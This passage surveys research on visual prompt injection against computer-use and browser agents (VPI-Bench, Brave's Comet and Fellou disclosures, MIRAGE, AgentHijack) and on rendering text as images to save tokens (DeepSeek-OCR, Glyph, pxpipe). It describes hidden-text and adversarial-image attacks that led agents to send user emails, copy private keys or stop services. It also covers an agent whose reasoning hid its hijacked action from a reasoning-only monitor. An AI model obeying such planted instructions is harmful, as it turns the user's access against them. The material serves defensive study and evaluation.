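| Text used to attract attention | Screenshots only, desktop | Tagged screenshots and tree, desktop | Tagged screenshots and tree, web |
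|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

The virus warning worked almost as well as the real request on the agent that had only screenshots, and much less well on agents that also received it as text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text made the difference, which would mean that this training did not fully carry over to words in pictures. In the Cisco experiment with harmful requests, however, GPT-4o and Claude were more cautious with images than with text, so neither result holds for every model and every kind of request.

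The attack on the screenshot agent also depended on including the pop-up's coordinates in its text. Without them, the attack's success rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3%. An advertiser may not know the coordinates, so a real attack of this kind would probably have succeeded much less often than reported.

Telling the agent in its system prompt to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. A more specific warning, repeated at every step, helped more, but the attack regained some of its success when the researchers removed a couple of words from the pop-up. The agent then clicked the pop-up in only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks, because every step gave the attack another chance.

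In one successful attack, the agent's written reasoning correctly described the field it was supposed to click, but its action followed the pop-up. Software that monitors only an agent's reasoning would have missed this.

### VPI-Bench follows the attack to its result

Clicking a pop-up may be harmless, so Cao and colleagues built a benchmark in which each attack has a further goal, such as getting the agent to delete files, run commands or send private documents to a stranger. *VPI-Bench* has 306 test cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker's text appears in a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites and in an ordinary message or email on the other two. The test computer has a file of invented bank details for attacks that call for them.

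The researchers measured how often agents attempted the malicious task and how often they completed it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. The table gives both rates for four of the eight agents, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
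| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4% | 17.8 / 12.2% | 1.1 / 0% | 53.9 / 51.3% | 46.2 / 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7% | 59.4 / 36.7% | 19.4 / 16.7% | 59.0 / 46.2% | 38.5 / 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100 / 100% | 100 / 98.3% | 100 / 96.5% | 23.3 / 16.7% | 41.7 / 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 100 / 96.5% | 100 / 84.2% | 100 / 96.5% | 80.0 / 76.7% | 56.7 / 50.0% |

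*First figure: attempted. Second figure: completed.*

The benchmark's name stands for visual prompt injection, but its malicious text is in the HTML as well as visible on the page, so a filter that reads the HTML could have read it. The benchmark therefore does not test images alone. The tests of the two computer-use agents come closest, because Anthropic's tool works from screenshots, whereas the browser agents could also use the HTML.

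Cao and colleagues attribute Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower rates in computer use to Anthropic's defences, which the browser agents lacked. They may be right, but the two kinds of agent also received different information and ran different test cases. On Messenger, the supposedly unprotected browser version did better.

For screenshot agents, an attack seems to work best when it resembles the task the user has set. The BBC task was to summarise the news, which requires no access to files or accounts, and both computer-use agents had their lowest attack rates there. The researchers tested this idea directly on the email platform, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a browser agent. It attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Its overall email figure of 56.7% is the average of the two, so it is a poor guide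 to either situation. An unrelated task is not enough protection by itself, since the browser agents still failed almost every time on the BBC site.

An agent can also resist the attack without noticing it, or notice it and say so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the attack in 64.4% of Booking cases, against 16.7% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On email, both did so in fewer than 16% of cases, perhaps because it is normal for an email to ask someone to do something. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and researchers have since retested the method on models from 2026.

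### Brave's attacks on Comet and Fellou

VPI-Bench used open-source agent software on imitation websites. In October 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported attacks on two finished products, Perplexity's Comet and the Fellou browser. Chaikin and Sahib describe both attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

Comet lets users ask its assistant questions about screenshots of web pages. The researchers hid instructions in a picture on a page by writing them in a colour that barely stood out from the background. In the demonstration, the user took a screenshot and asked who the author was. Comet passed the question and the hidden text to the model without distinguishing between them. According to Willison, the assistant followed the instructions, which told it to find the user's email address on an account page and send it to another site.

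Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used OCR to extract the text from the screenshot, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, Perplexity could have run a text filter on the extracted words.

Fellou's users only had to ask the browser to go to a page, and Fellou sent the page's visible content to its model along with the request. The attacker's instructions were written openly on the page. The agent opened the user's Gmail account to read the title of a recent email, which it had been instructed to send to the attacker's site. Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, but it trusted visible ones.

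The two attacks therefore exploited different weaknesses. The attack on Comet used an image containing text the user could not see, and required the user to take a screenshot. The attack on Fellou was an ordinary prompt injection that did not depend on an image. A careful user could have read the text, but only after asking the browser to open the page, and that request was enough to start the attack.

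Both attacks also got around the same-origin policy, a browser protection that stops one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent in the browser has the user's access to every site where they are logged in, so a sentence on an unknown page can make it open the user's email account even if the email service has no security flaw. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from regular browsing and letting the agent open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks.

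Brave notified Fellou on 20 August 2025 and Perplexity on 1 October, then published details of both attacks on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply or fix from either company, and Willison also found it unclear whether they had fixed the problems. Brave withheld a third finding at the vendor's request and later disclosed it as a prompt injection in the Opera Neon browser. Brave did not say in its update to the original post whether that attack used an image.

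### MIRAGE and the space of one advertisement

Comet's hidden text was still text, so OCR with suitable contrast settings might find it. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) returned to calculated pictures. The attacker is a merchant or advertiser on a trustworthy website who controls one rectangle of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. They cannot change the page's code or anything outside the rectangle.

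MIRAGE alters an ordinary picture, such as an existing advertisement, using a diffusion model, which is an image generator that produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. It adds some noise to the advertisement and uses the generator to restore it, steering each step towards a picture that makes the agent more likely to choose the attacker's action. A second calculation adjusts individual pixels in the darkest areas, where people are less likely to notice. The result still looks like an advertisement and contains no written command. Preparing one picture takes about an hour.

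Dai and colleagues explain the effect by the way a model distributes attention among image tokens. Each token has a score s, and its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights add up to one, so increasing the weight of some tokens reduces the weight of the rest. Suppose a screenshot has 1,000 tokens with equal scores and the attacker controls 100 of them, which together have 10% of the weight. If the attacker raises their scores by 5, the weight of each relative to the other 900 tokens grows by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, and together the 100 tokens have about 94% of the weight. A small region can therefore receive most of the weight in a large picture, although this example does not prove that this happened in every successful attack.

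The researchers tested the method with two agent programs, SeeAct and OpenClaw, on 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. SeeAct first has the model describe the next action from the screenshot, then uses the page's HTML to select the matching button or link. An attack has to get through both stages to have any effect.

| Agent and model | Attacker's action described | Attacker's action selected |
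|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | single stage | 98.5% |

Written instructions in the same rectangle succeeded far less often, at most 27% of the time on SeeAct after both stages and 44.2% on OpenClaw. The 2024 pop-ups reached 9.8% and 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues had reported 86% for those pop-ups, but they counted any click on the pop-up, while Dai and colleagues required one exact action. The two studies also used different models.

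MIRAGE's high rates depend on the attacker being able to compute gradients on the same model that the victim's agent uses. The researchers tested only open models and acknowledge this limit. Google's Gemini also wrote the malicious actions with access to the user's request, so they may fit the task better than anything an advertiser could prepare in advance. The actions were fairly mild. In one example, a user wants to add a series to a watchlist, and the agent clicks a button in the advertisement instead.

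The evidence that people would not notice the pictures is weaker. Dai and colleagues showed 30 participants ten pairs of screenshots each and asked which screenshot in each pair looked malicious. Each pair had one screenshot from MIRAGE and one from a rival attack. Participants chose MIRAGE's only 8 times according to the paper's text, but the figures in its table add up to 22 of 300. Both numbers are low, but the participants never compared MIRAGE with a clean page. The study therefore shows only that MIRAGE's pictures look less suspicious than those of rival attacks, many of which contained an obvious command.

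### AgentHijack and the losses between output and effect

MIRAGE's test ends at the agent's next action, while Liu and colleagues' experiment, published in September 2026, continues until something changes on the computer. They also used a calculated picture without written instructions. It had nearly four times the area of MIRAGE's rectangle, and they placed it on two web pages they controlled, a GitHub project page and a copy of CSDN (a Chinese site for software developers).

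They combined 15 malicious goals with two pages and four harmless user tasks, which makes 120 cases, and ran each case on five open models. The goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a service. The 600 cases produced three very different success rates:

- **T-ASR, 84.5% (507 cases).** The model's output contained the attacker's complete target text.
- **TAPR, 47.0% (282 cases).** The parser recognised the output as the attacker's intended action.
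- **E2E-ASR, 20.3% (122 cases).** A check of the computer afterwards found the change that the attacker wanted, such as a copied file.

Of the 507 successes at the first stage, only 282 (about 56%) carried over to the second, and 122 of those (about 43%) carried over to the third. There were also large differences between models that the average does not show.

| Model | Target text in output | Accepted by parser | Change on the computer |
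|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes. Without it, the final rate would be 55 out of 480, or 11.5%. UI-TARS produced the target text every time, but the attack never changed anything on its computer.

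The first drop occurs because an attacker's command works only if it arrives in the format that the parser expects. Aguvis often surrounded it with explanations or produced only fragments, while UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place. Some of the loss may simply come from the change from stored screenshots to live pages. Liu and colleagues describe T-ASR in their method as an offline measure, which means the model receives a stored screenshot, although they list it with the online results. On a live page, the browser may crop or compress the picture, or shift the layout slightly, and any of these changes can weaken a calculated pattern.

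The second drop happens after the parser has accepted the command. The agent may type it into the wrong window, carry out the steps in the wrong order, or lack the necessary permissions. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and both Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Apart from the missing permissions, these are mostly failures of competence. But the larger Qwen model was the safer of the two, so better agents are not necessarily easier to exploit.

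As in MIRAGE, the attacker had calculated the picture using the same model that the agent used. In a separate test, the picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position but in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions, so a change in page layout could be enough to defeat the attack. The harmless tasks also favoured the attacker, because they all required the agent to open a terminal (a window for typed commands), which the attacks needed too. VPI-Bench had already found that attacks work better when they resemble the user's task.

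These conditions make the 20.3% a poor estimate of an ordinary user's risk, but they are less reassuring for a company that runs a published model on a predictable set of web pages.

The pop-up study, VPI-Bench, Brave's disclosure, MIRAGE and AgentHijack all describe demonstrations by researchers, and none reports an attack through an image on a real victim. However, a victim might not notice such an attack. In one of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks, the user had asked for help installing a program. The agent opened a terminal, copied the file that the attacker wanted, and then went back to the installation.

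## Sending text as pictures to save tokens, October 2025 to mid-2026

With optical context compression, the user's own software draws ordinary text, such as a log file or an old conversation, as an image to save tokens. An attacker who plants an instruction in that log file only has to write plain text, whereas the attacks described so far used words that were already in a picture or on a screen. The victim's software then turns the planted text into a visual prompt injection. The technique also causes errors without an attacker, because models sometimes misread the small text and give no sign of it.

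### Why a picture of text can cost less than the text

A tokenizer uses roughly one token for every four characters of ordinary English. It uses more for code, tables of data and random identifiers, which contain few common words. The number of tokens in an image depends only on its width and height, so a blank page uses as many as a page of small print with the same dimensions. Fitting as many legible characters as possible into each page therefore saves the most tokens.

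Providers charge by the token, and a model's context window limits how many tokens it can accept at once. Computation also grows faster than the text, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Text stored as a picture usually makes a larger file, but the token savings depend on how much information each token can carry. A text token chosen from a vocabulary of about 129,000 entries carries about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. An image token does not have to match a vocabulary entry, so it could in principle carry the content of many text tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether a network can encode that much in one image token and recover it.

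### DeepSeek-OCR

The Chinese company DeepSeek published such an experiment in October 2025. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, trained a model to transcribe pages from far fewer image tokens than usual. For a page of 1024 by 1024 pixels, it works as follows:

1. The model cuts the page into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
2. A small network processes the patches, mostly comparing each one only with its neighbours.
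3. Two further layers merge the result to a sixteenth of its length, which leaves 256 image tokens.
4. A larger network compares all 256 tokens with one another.
5. A language model writes out the text.

Comparing every part of a page with every other part takes a lot of computation, so the model does it only after the merging. Smaller pages need fewer image tokens: 100 for a page of 640 by 640 pixels, and 64 for one of 512 by 512.

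The compression ratio is the number of tokens the text would have needed divided by the number of image tokens. Wei and colleagues tested the two smallest sizes on 100 English pages and measured the precision of the transcription.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Precision with 64 image tokens | Precision with 100 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 96.5% (10.5×) | 98.5% (6.7×) |
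| 700–800 | 28 | 93.8% (11.8×) | 97.3% (7.5×) |
| 800–900 | 28 | 83.8% (13.2×) | 96.8% (8.5×) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 85.9% (15.1×) | 96.8% (9.7×) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 79.3% (16.5×) | 91.5% (10.6×) |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 76.4% (17.7×) | 89.8% (11.3×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 59.1% (19.7×) | 87.1% (12.6×) |

*Compression ratio in brackets.*

The paper's headline figures are about 97% precision below tenfold compression and about 60% at twentyfold, though the second figure comes from just four pages. Even at the same ratio of about 10.5, precision was 96.5% on the shortest pages and 91.5% on longer ones, perhaps because longer documents have more complicated layouts. All the figures are slightly too low, because the model's output format did not quite match the reference text.

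Wei and colleagues suggest using the technique for an assistant's memory. Software would draw the older part of a conversation as images and keep shrinking them as they age, so that old messages gradually blur. They compare this to human forgetting. Such forgetting may be tolerable in a chatbot, but an agent might need an account number from the first message at the end of a long task, when that message would be the blurriest. Wei and colleagues tested only transcription and acknowledge that this is not enough to validate the idea. They planned further tests, including searches for single facts in long material.

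### Glyph

In the same month, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI tried something closer to practical use. In *Glyph*, they trained a model to answer questions from pages of rendered text without transcribing them first. Their example is *Jane Eyre*, which takes about 240,000 tokens as text but about 80,000 as images, so a model with a window of 128,000 tokens can read the whole novel only as images.

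The team continued training a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model on long texts rendered as images in many styles. Training tasks included transcribing pages, reading documents in which images replaced some passages, and completing missing parts. To find a good page layout, the team had a language model propose changes to settings such as font size, spacing and resolution, and a program tested each layout for accuracy and compression. Finally, they trained the model further on questions and answers using the best layout found.

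On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Glyph scored 50.6% while compressing the text 3.3-fold on average. Qwen3-8B, a text model of similar size, scored 47.5% on the uncompressed text. Glyph processed the input up to 4.8 times faster than the text model it was built on.

Its results were more mixed on Ruler, a benchmark that includes searches for specific items in long texts. Cheng and colleagues rendered the same material at three resolutions.

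| Dots per inch | Average compression | Score on Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.0× | 72.2% |
| 96 | 2.2× | 91.2% |
| 120 | 1.2× | 94.7% |

The best text model of similar size scored 88.6% on Ruler. Glyph scored higher with about half the tokens, but well below it at fourfold compression. The paper's claim of three- to fourfold compression at comparable accuracy therefore holds for LongBench but not for Ruler.

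Cheng and colleagues left one of Ruler's tasks out of these scores because vision-language models do so poorly on it. The task uses UUIDs, the long random identifiers that software assigns to records. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of the time, often confused characters or put them in the wrong order. Cheng and colleagues argue that such cases have little effect on most tasks. That is plausible for questions about novels and reports, but agents constantly use identifiers to specify files, customers and payments.

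### pxpipe and ordinary commercial models

DeepSeek-OCR and Glyph required special training. In mid-2026 two tools, snapcompact and pxpipe, applied the same idea to commercial models that users cannot retrain. pxpipe is used mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It runs on the user's computer and intercepts each request from the coding agent to the model provider. It turns the bulky parts into images, then forwards them with the rest of the request unchanged.

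For Claude models, a page is 1568 pixels wide and 728 high, and each character occupies 5 by 8 pixels. At Anthropic's rate of one token per 28-by-28 block, the arithmetic for a full page is simple:

```text
Characters:  312 columns × 91 rows            = 28,392
Tokens:      (1568 ÷ 28) × (728 ÷ 28) = 56 × 26 = 1,456
Density:     28,392 ÷ 1,456                   ≈ 19.5 characters per token
```

The dimensions keep the page within the provider's size limits, so it isn't shrunk. At half the width, each character would be only 2.5 pixels wide. Even at full size, a 28-pixel block spans 5.6 characters across and 3.5 lines down, so a typical image token covers pieces of several unrelated lines.

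The project measured 18.9 characters per token, slightly below the calculated 19.5 because real pages are rarely completely full. However, the project's README also gives about 3.1 characters per image token on real Claude Code traffic. At that density, a page would hold only about 4,500 characters and be five-sixths empty.

The README does not explain the difference, which affects its advice to users. It warns that the tool loses money on sparse prose, which has 3.5 characters per text token. That would be true if images held 3.1 characters per token, but not if they held 18.9. In another of the project's tests, text with an estimated 3.7 characters per token needed 81% fewer tokens as images. The lower figure may be an average over whole requests or date from an earlier page layout. The calculation for a full page in the current layout agrees with the higher measurement.

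The tool does not convert everything:

| Converted to images | Left as text |
|---|---|
| The system prompt and the documentation of tools | System instructions added later that the provider does not cache |
| Older conversation history | Recent turns and the user's messages |
| Large tool results, such as file contents, command output and logs | Small tool results and sparse prose |
| | The model's new answers |

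A tool result counts as large at about 6,000 characters of dense text. According to the README, pxpipe leaves the user's messages alone, but older history presumably includes the user's earlier messages, so this protection may apply only to recent ones. pxpipe also adds a text list of up to 96 strings that have to be exact, such as numbers and identifiers, but the list includes only strings that the software recognises.

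Strangers can control tool results more easily than any other part of an agent's input, because tool results include downloaded files and web content. A text-only filter can check these results between the agent and pxpipe, but not after pxpipe has turned them into a picture. Pxpipe may also convert the system prompt, which could change how much authority the model gives it.

#### Savings and quality

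The project reports that pxpipe cut the bill by 59% across 13,709 requests. That figure includes requests pxpipe left unchanged and the cost of the model's answers. In a later sample of 8,904 compressed requests, the reduction was about 70%. For each request, the software gets a count from Anthropic of the tokens the original version would have used and compares it with the actual charge.

This is a sensible way to measure the saving on a single request, but it cannot show whether the agent needs more requests to finish the job, for instance because it misread something and had to reread it. In a demonstration, a session cost $6.06 with pxpipe and $42.21 without it. The pxpipe session needed an extra reminder to put the answer in the requested format.

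The tests of programming ability are small. Claude Fable 5 solved ten out of ten problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, both with and without pxpipe. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 14 of 19 with pxpipe and 15 of 19 without. It solved the problem that made the difference in three repeat runs, so chance is a good explanation for the gap. But the perfect score on SWE-bench Lite is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 74% would get ten out of ten about one time in 20.

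All these figures come from the project itself, and according to its README, AI agents running behind pxpipe wrote most of the code and documentation. The figures are useful as a description of the tool and a first indication of its quality, but they are not an independent evaluation.

### Silent misreading

The project's most interesting result is that models failed to reproduce random strings exactly. Its developers put 12-character hexadecimal strings (digits 0 to 9 and letters a to f) into dense pages and asked models to copy them. The table compares the results with those of easier tests on the content of such pages.

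| Model | Arithmetic | Gist of the text | Answers invented about things never stated | Exact 12-character strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | 100/100 | 98/98 | 0/16 | 14/15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100/100 | 98/98 | 0/16 | 13/15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100/100 | 94/98 | 0/16 | 2/15 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100/100 | 97/98 | 0/16 | 0/15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98/100 | 83/98 | 4/16 | 0/15 |

Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 read the pages for meaning almost perfectly but got nearly every exact string wrong. They returned plausible but wrong strings instead of reporting that the characters were illegible, which is why *pxpipe* describes the errors as silent.

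A small difference in how accurately models read individual characters can produce a large difference in how often they get exact strings right. If a model reads each character correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all 12 right with probability q¹². Fable 5's 13 out of 15 corresponds to q ≈ 98.8%, and Opus 5's 2 out of 15 to q ≈ 84.5%. A person or a model can usually understand an English sentence with 84.5% of its characters right, but an identifier has no surrounding words to reveal a wrong character.

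With only fifteen strings per model, Fable 5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The rows also come from different page layouts, so small gaps between models mean little. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is harder to dismiss, since pxpipe uses the same layout for both. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok are off by default.

Larger characters can help models read the text, but they use more tokens. Qwen 3.8 went from 0 to 11 correct strings out of 15 when the developers gave it bigger characters, while Grok still got none right. The larger layout for GPT-5.6 Sol needs far more pages. A test text of 454,045 characters took 23,856 tokens in the small layout for Claude and 65,424 in the one for Sol, which reduced the saving from 81% to 47%.

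Redrawing the characters had a more limited effect. Fable 5 often confused H with K, and redrawing the K cut that error rate from 47.2% to 18.7% without adding tokens, but the model got no better at reproducing complete identifiers.

### How much of the reading is guessing

A language model can also fill in a blurred word using its predictions about what comes next, which researchers call language priors. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, January 2026) measured how far DeepSeek-OCR depends on these priors by giving it text that is hard to predict.

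They rendered 112 English pages as images and made altered versions. One replaced key words with absurd ones, so "butterfly" became "breadflutter". Another swapped two letters in a tenth of the words. The most extreme consisted entirely of random letters in word-like groups of two to ten.

| Text on the page | 64 image tokens | 100 image tokens | 256 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
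| Absurd words substituted | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters exchanged in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", which helps if the original contained a typo but is wrong if someone wanted an exact copy. It transcribed the name of a newspaper, the "Squeaker", as "Square". When given random letters, it produced other strings of letters, some of them vaguely pronounceable.

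Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the model's accuracy at high compression comes from language rather than from recognising what is on the page. The experiment supports part of this conclusion, since with 64 tokens the model clearly could not have transcribed the English pages so well without relying on predictable language.

Relying on the predictability of language is a legitimate way to compress text. Random letters contain far more information than English words of the same length, so any method with a fixed amount of space has to lose more of them. Ordinary compression programs such as ZIP also use the regularity of language, but a ZIP file returns exactly the original text, however strange, while DeepSeek-OCR returns something plausible when its image tokens don't determine the original text.

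The same team tested other systems on the random letters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model, fell from 98.7% on English to 56.8%. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional OCR system that finds the text on a page before recognising it, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the characters were legible to software designed to recognise them. MonkeyOCR-3B still scored 80.0%, so the paper overstates its finding when it says that models that read the page in one step generally drop by 40 to 60 points. It is unclear whether MonkeyOCR-3B belongs in that group, however, because Wei and colleagues class a smaller version of it as conventional.

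The paper also reports that DeepSeek-OCR collapses at around 10,000 text tokens. The test put ever longer stories into a single image, whereas Glyph and pxpipe spread long texts over many pages. The result therefore shows the limit of one image and does not mean that compression fails for long documents. Given a 3,000-token story about a phonograph as 256 image tokens, the model began its transcription with a fluent sentence about the growth of the internet, which the story did not mention.

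These results make an average precision of 97% less reassuring for agents. If a model fills gaps from its knowledge of language, its errors will tend to fall on text which that knowledge can't predict, such as identifiers, unusual names and amounts of money. The transcription of a page can therefore score very well on average but still contain a wrong account number.

### When an agent acts on a wrong string

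A chatbot that misreads a number gives a wrong answer, which the user may be able to check. An agent can put the number straight into a tool call. What happens next depends on what the string was for:

- **A hash**, a fingerprint calculated from a file, is usually fairly safe to get wrong. The software finds no file with that fingerprint and reports an error. The danger is that the agent then takes a correct file for a corrupted one, or looks for a way around the check.
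- **An account number** may contain check digits, as international bank account numbers do, and the bank's software will then reject most misreadings. Many customer and invoice numbers have no such protection, and one wrong digit may identify another customer.
- **An address** is the worst case. An email to a slightly wrong address may reach a stranger who really exists, and a payment to a wrong cryptocurrency address may be impossible to recover.

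None of this requires an attacker, but it could help one. For example, an agent could misread the name of a software package and install a malicious package with a similar name. Neither the pxpipe project nor the three papers report such a case.

An investigator would also have trouble finding the cause of the mistake, because the original file contains the right address, as does the picture on close inspection, and the wrong one appears only in the agent's action. Conventional OCR can attach a confidence score to each character and flag the doubtful ones for a person to check, but a vision-language model normally makes no transcript, so there are no transcribed characters to score.

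The *pxpipe* project acknowledges one such failure in several weeks of daily use, when a model confidently misremembered a person's name from an old conversation. According to its README, coding is more forgiving because an agent normally rereads a file before changing it. That seems right as long as the file comes back as text, but a large file may come back as another picture.

The project advises keeping identifiers, hashes and passwords as text. Developers can mark passages to stay as text, or give work that needs exact strings to a second agent running on a model for which pxpipe does not convert text. Both options require someone to know in advance which strings will matter. The software can also return the original text of a converted passage, so an agent could in principle fetch the exact value just before using it. As of July 2026, the project had not tested an automatic version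 of this or built a dedicated safeguard for text that must be exact.

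## Trust labels and refusals when context becomes a picture, 2026

Drawing text as an image can make a model misread details such as an account number, and it can also remove information about who wrote the text. Chat software labels each message so that a model can tell an operator's rules from a user's request, and a user's request from a downloaded web page. These labels are part of the request's structure, separate from the words of the messages, so they can be lost when a tool such as pxpipe draws several messages on one page.

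Two studies from 2026 give conflicting answers on whether models refuse harmful requests in pictures as reliably as those in text. Neither tests whether a model can resist instructions from a third party.

### How a chat request labels text

A developer sends a chat model a list of messages, each with a role. System messages contain the operator's rules, user messages contain the user's requests, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier answers. Tool results contain whatever a program returned, such as a file or a web page. The provider's software joins the messages into one sequence and inserts special marker tokens between them. If the software handles typed text properly, typing a marker's characters produces only ordinary tokens, so an outsider can't forge a marker.

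The markers are just tokens. They affect the model only because its developer has trained it to treat the text after them differently. OpenAI calls its rules for this the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, which the model uses to settle conflicts.

The 2024 version of these rules, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, ranks the platform (OpenAI itself) above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above tools. It also treats quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs and multimodal data, which includes images, as untrusted by default, whatever message they arrive in. The model should treat any instructions in them as information. In the 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, guidelines rank below the user, and the model ignores untrusted data by default.

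Treating pictures as untrusted makes sense for a photographed receipt or a web banner, but less so for optical context compression, where the picture may contain the user's own earlier instructions.

Anthropic's format has fewer roles. According to *Messages*, Anthropic's API reference, a message comes from either the user or the assistant, and the system prompt is sent in a separate field. An image can appear directly in a message, as something the user supplied, or inside a tool result, as something a tool returned. A tool result is a block within a message that carries the ID of the tool call it answers and, if necessary, an error flag. Because messages have no system role, an image in a message cannot carry the operator's label.

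### One tool result on its way into a picture

Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to publish anything without asking, then asks it to fix a bug described on a public forum. The agent downloads the forum page, where a stranger has planted an instruction. With pxpipe running, the page can reach the model in three forms:

1. If the page is short, pxpipe leaves it as text inside a tool result.
2. If the page is long and dense, pxpipe draws it as an image. The README describes converting the body of a tool result, so the image presumably stays inside the same block.
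3. Later in the session, pxpipe redraws older turns as pages of history. The user's warning, the agent's answers and the forum page can then all appear in one image.

| Information about the forum page | Text in a tool result | Image in a tool result | Part of a history page |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it came from a tool | Structure | Structure | At most, words on the page |
| Which tool call fetched it | Structure | Structure | At most, words on the page |
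| Where it ends and the next message begins | Structure | Structure | Layout and words on the page |
| Its characters, for a filter to check | Available | Not available | Not available |

The history page loses the labels because an image has a single position in the request, so everything on it gets the same role. Software can print a heading above each message to identify the writer, but the heading is just pixels, like the message below it, so a forum post could contain a line that looks exactly like a heading. Marker tokens prevent this when the messages are sent as text.

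Because the software draws the image and the stranger on the forum chooses only the characters, the software could put a coloured stripe beside all tool output, which would be hard to imitate in plain text. The model would still have to learn to respect the stripe, as it has learned to respect marker tokens.

Without reliable labels, the model may give the stranger's text more authority. Anthropic's interface combines consecutive user messages into one turn, so if pxpipe sends history pages as a user message just before the user's new request, the planted instruction and the real request arrive under the same label. The README does not specify which role these pages have.

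A model that treats every instruction in a picture as information, rather than something to follow, will treat the user's warning that way too and may publish something without asking, so no single rule about pictures gives the right result for both sentences on the page.

*pxpipe*'s developers evidently expect instructions to lose some authority when they are converted to images. They leave later additions to the system instructions as text so that these keep "system-level salience", although the README reports no test of this. But in the project's published example, the converted system prompt has a banner across the top with instructions for the model. An agent using pxpipe therefore has to follow the instructions in some images and ignore those in others.

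With OpenAI models, a tool result can quickly become part of a history page. By default, pxpipe keeps the six most recent completed tool calls and their results in the original format, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it keeps only one. A downloaded web page could then become part of the history after one more tool call.

The idea that lost labels make an agent easier to hijack is an inference from the message format and pxpipe's documentation, not an experimental result. Researchers could test it fairly simply by planting the same instruction in the same forum page, presenting it in each of the three forms, and counting how often the agent follows it. They would also have to check whether the agent still obeys the user's old warning, because a model that ignored everything on a history page would do very well on the first test but be of little use.

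### Karpathy's case for pixels

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that pictures could remove some security problems. He responded to DeepSeek-OCR in a post on X on 20 October 2025, suggesting that models should perhaps receive all their input as images, even when the original is plain text. Nolan (2025) quoted the opening in *DeepSeek’s new model sees text differently, opening new possibilities for enterprise AI*, and *Andrej Karpathy DeepSeek OCR* reproduces the whole post. Karpathy expected better compression and liked that images preserve bold and coloured text, but he mainly wanted to get rid of the tokenizer.

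A tokenizer is a separate program that developers do not train with the rest of the model. It has to handle Unicode and the encodings that turn Unicode's character numbers into bytes. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, while many other characters take two to four. The bytes after a character's first byte are called continuation bytes. Tokenizers that work on bytes can split a character, so a token may contain only part of it. Karpathy named continuation bytes as an example of a security and jailbreak risk.

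He also objected that two characters can look identical to a person but be different tokens to the model. The Latin "a" is Unicode 0061 and takes one byte, while the Cyrillic letter that most fonts draw the same way is 0430 and takes two. A simple filter that searches for "bank" will miss the word when it is spelled with the Cyrillic letter. When software renders both spellings as images, they look the same to the model too.

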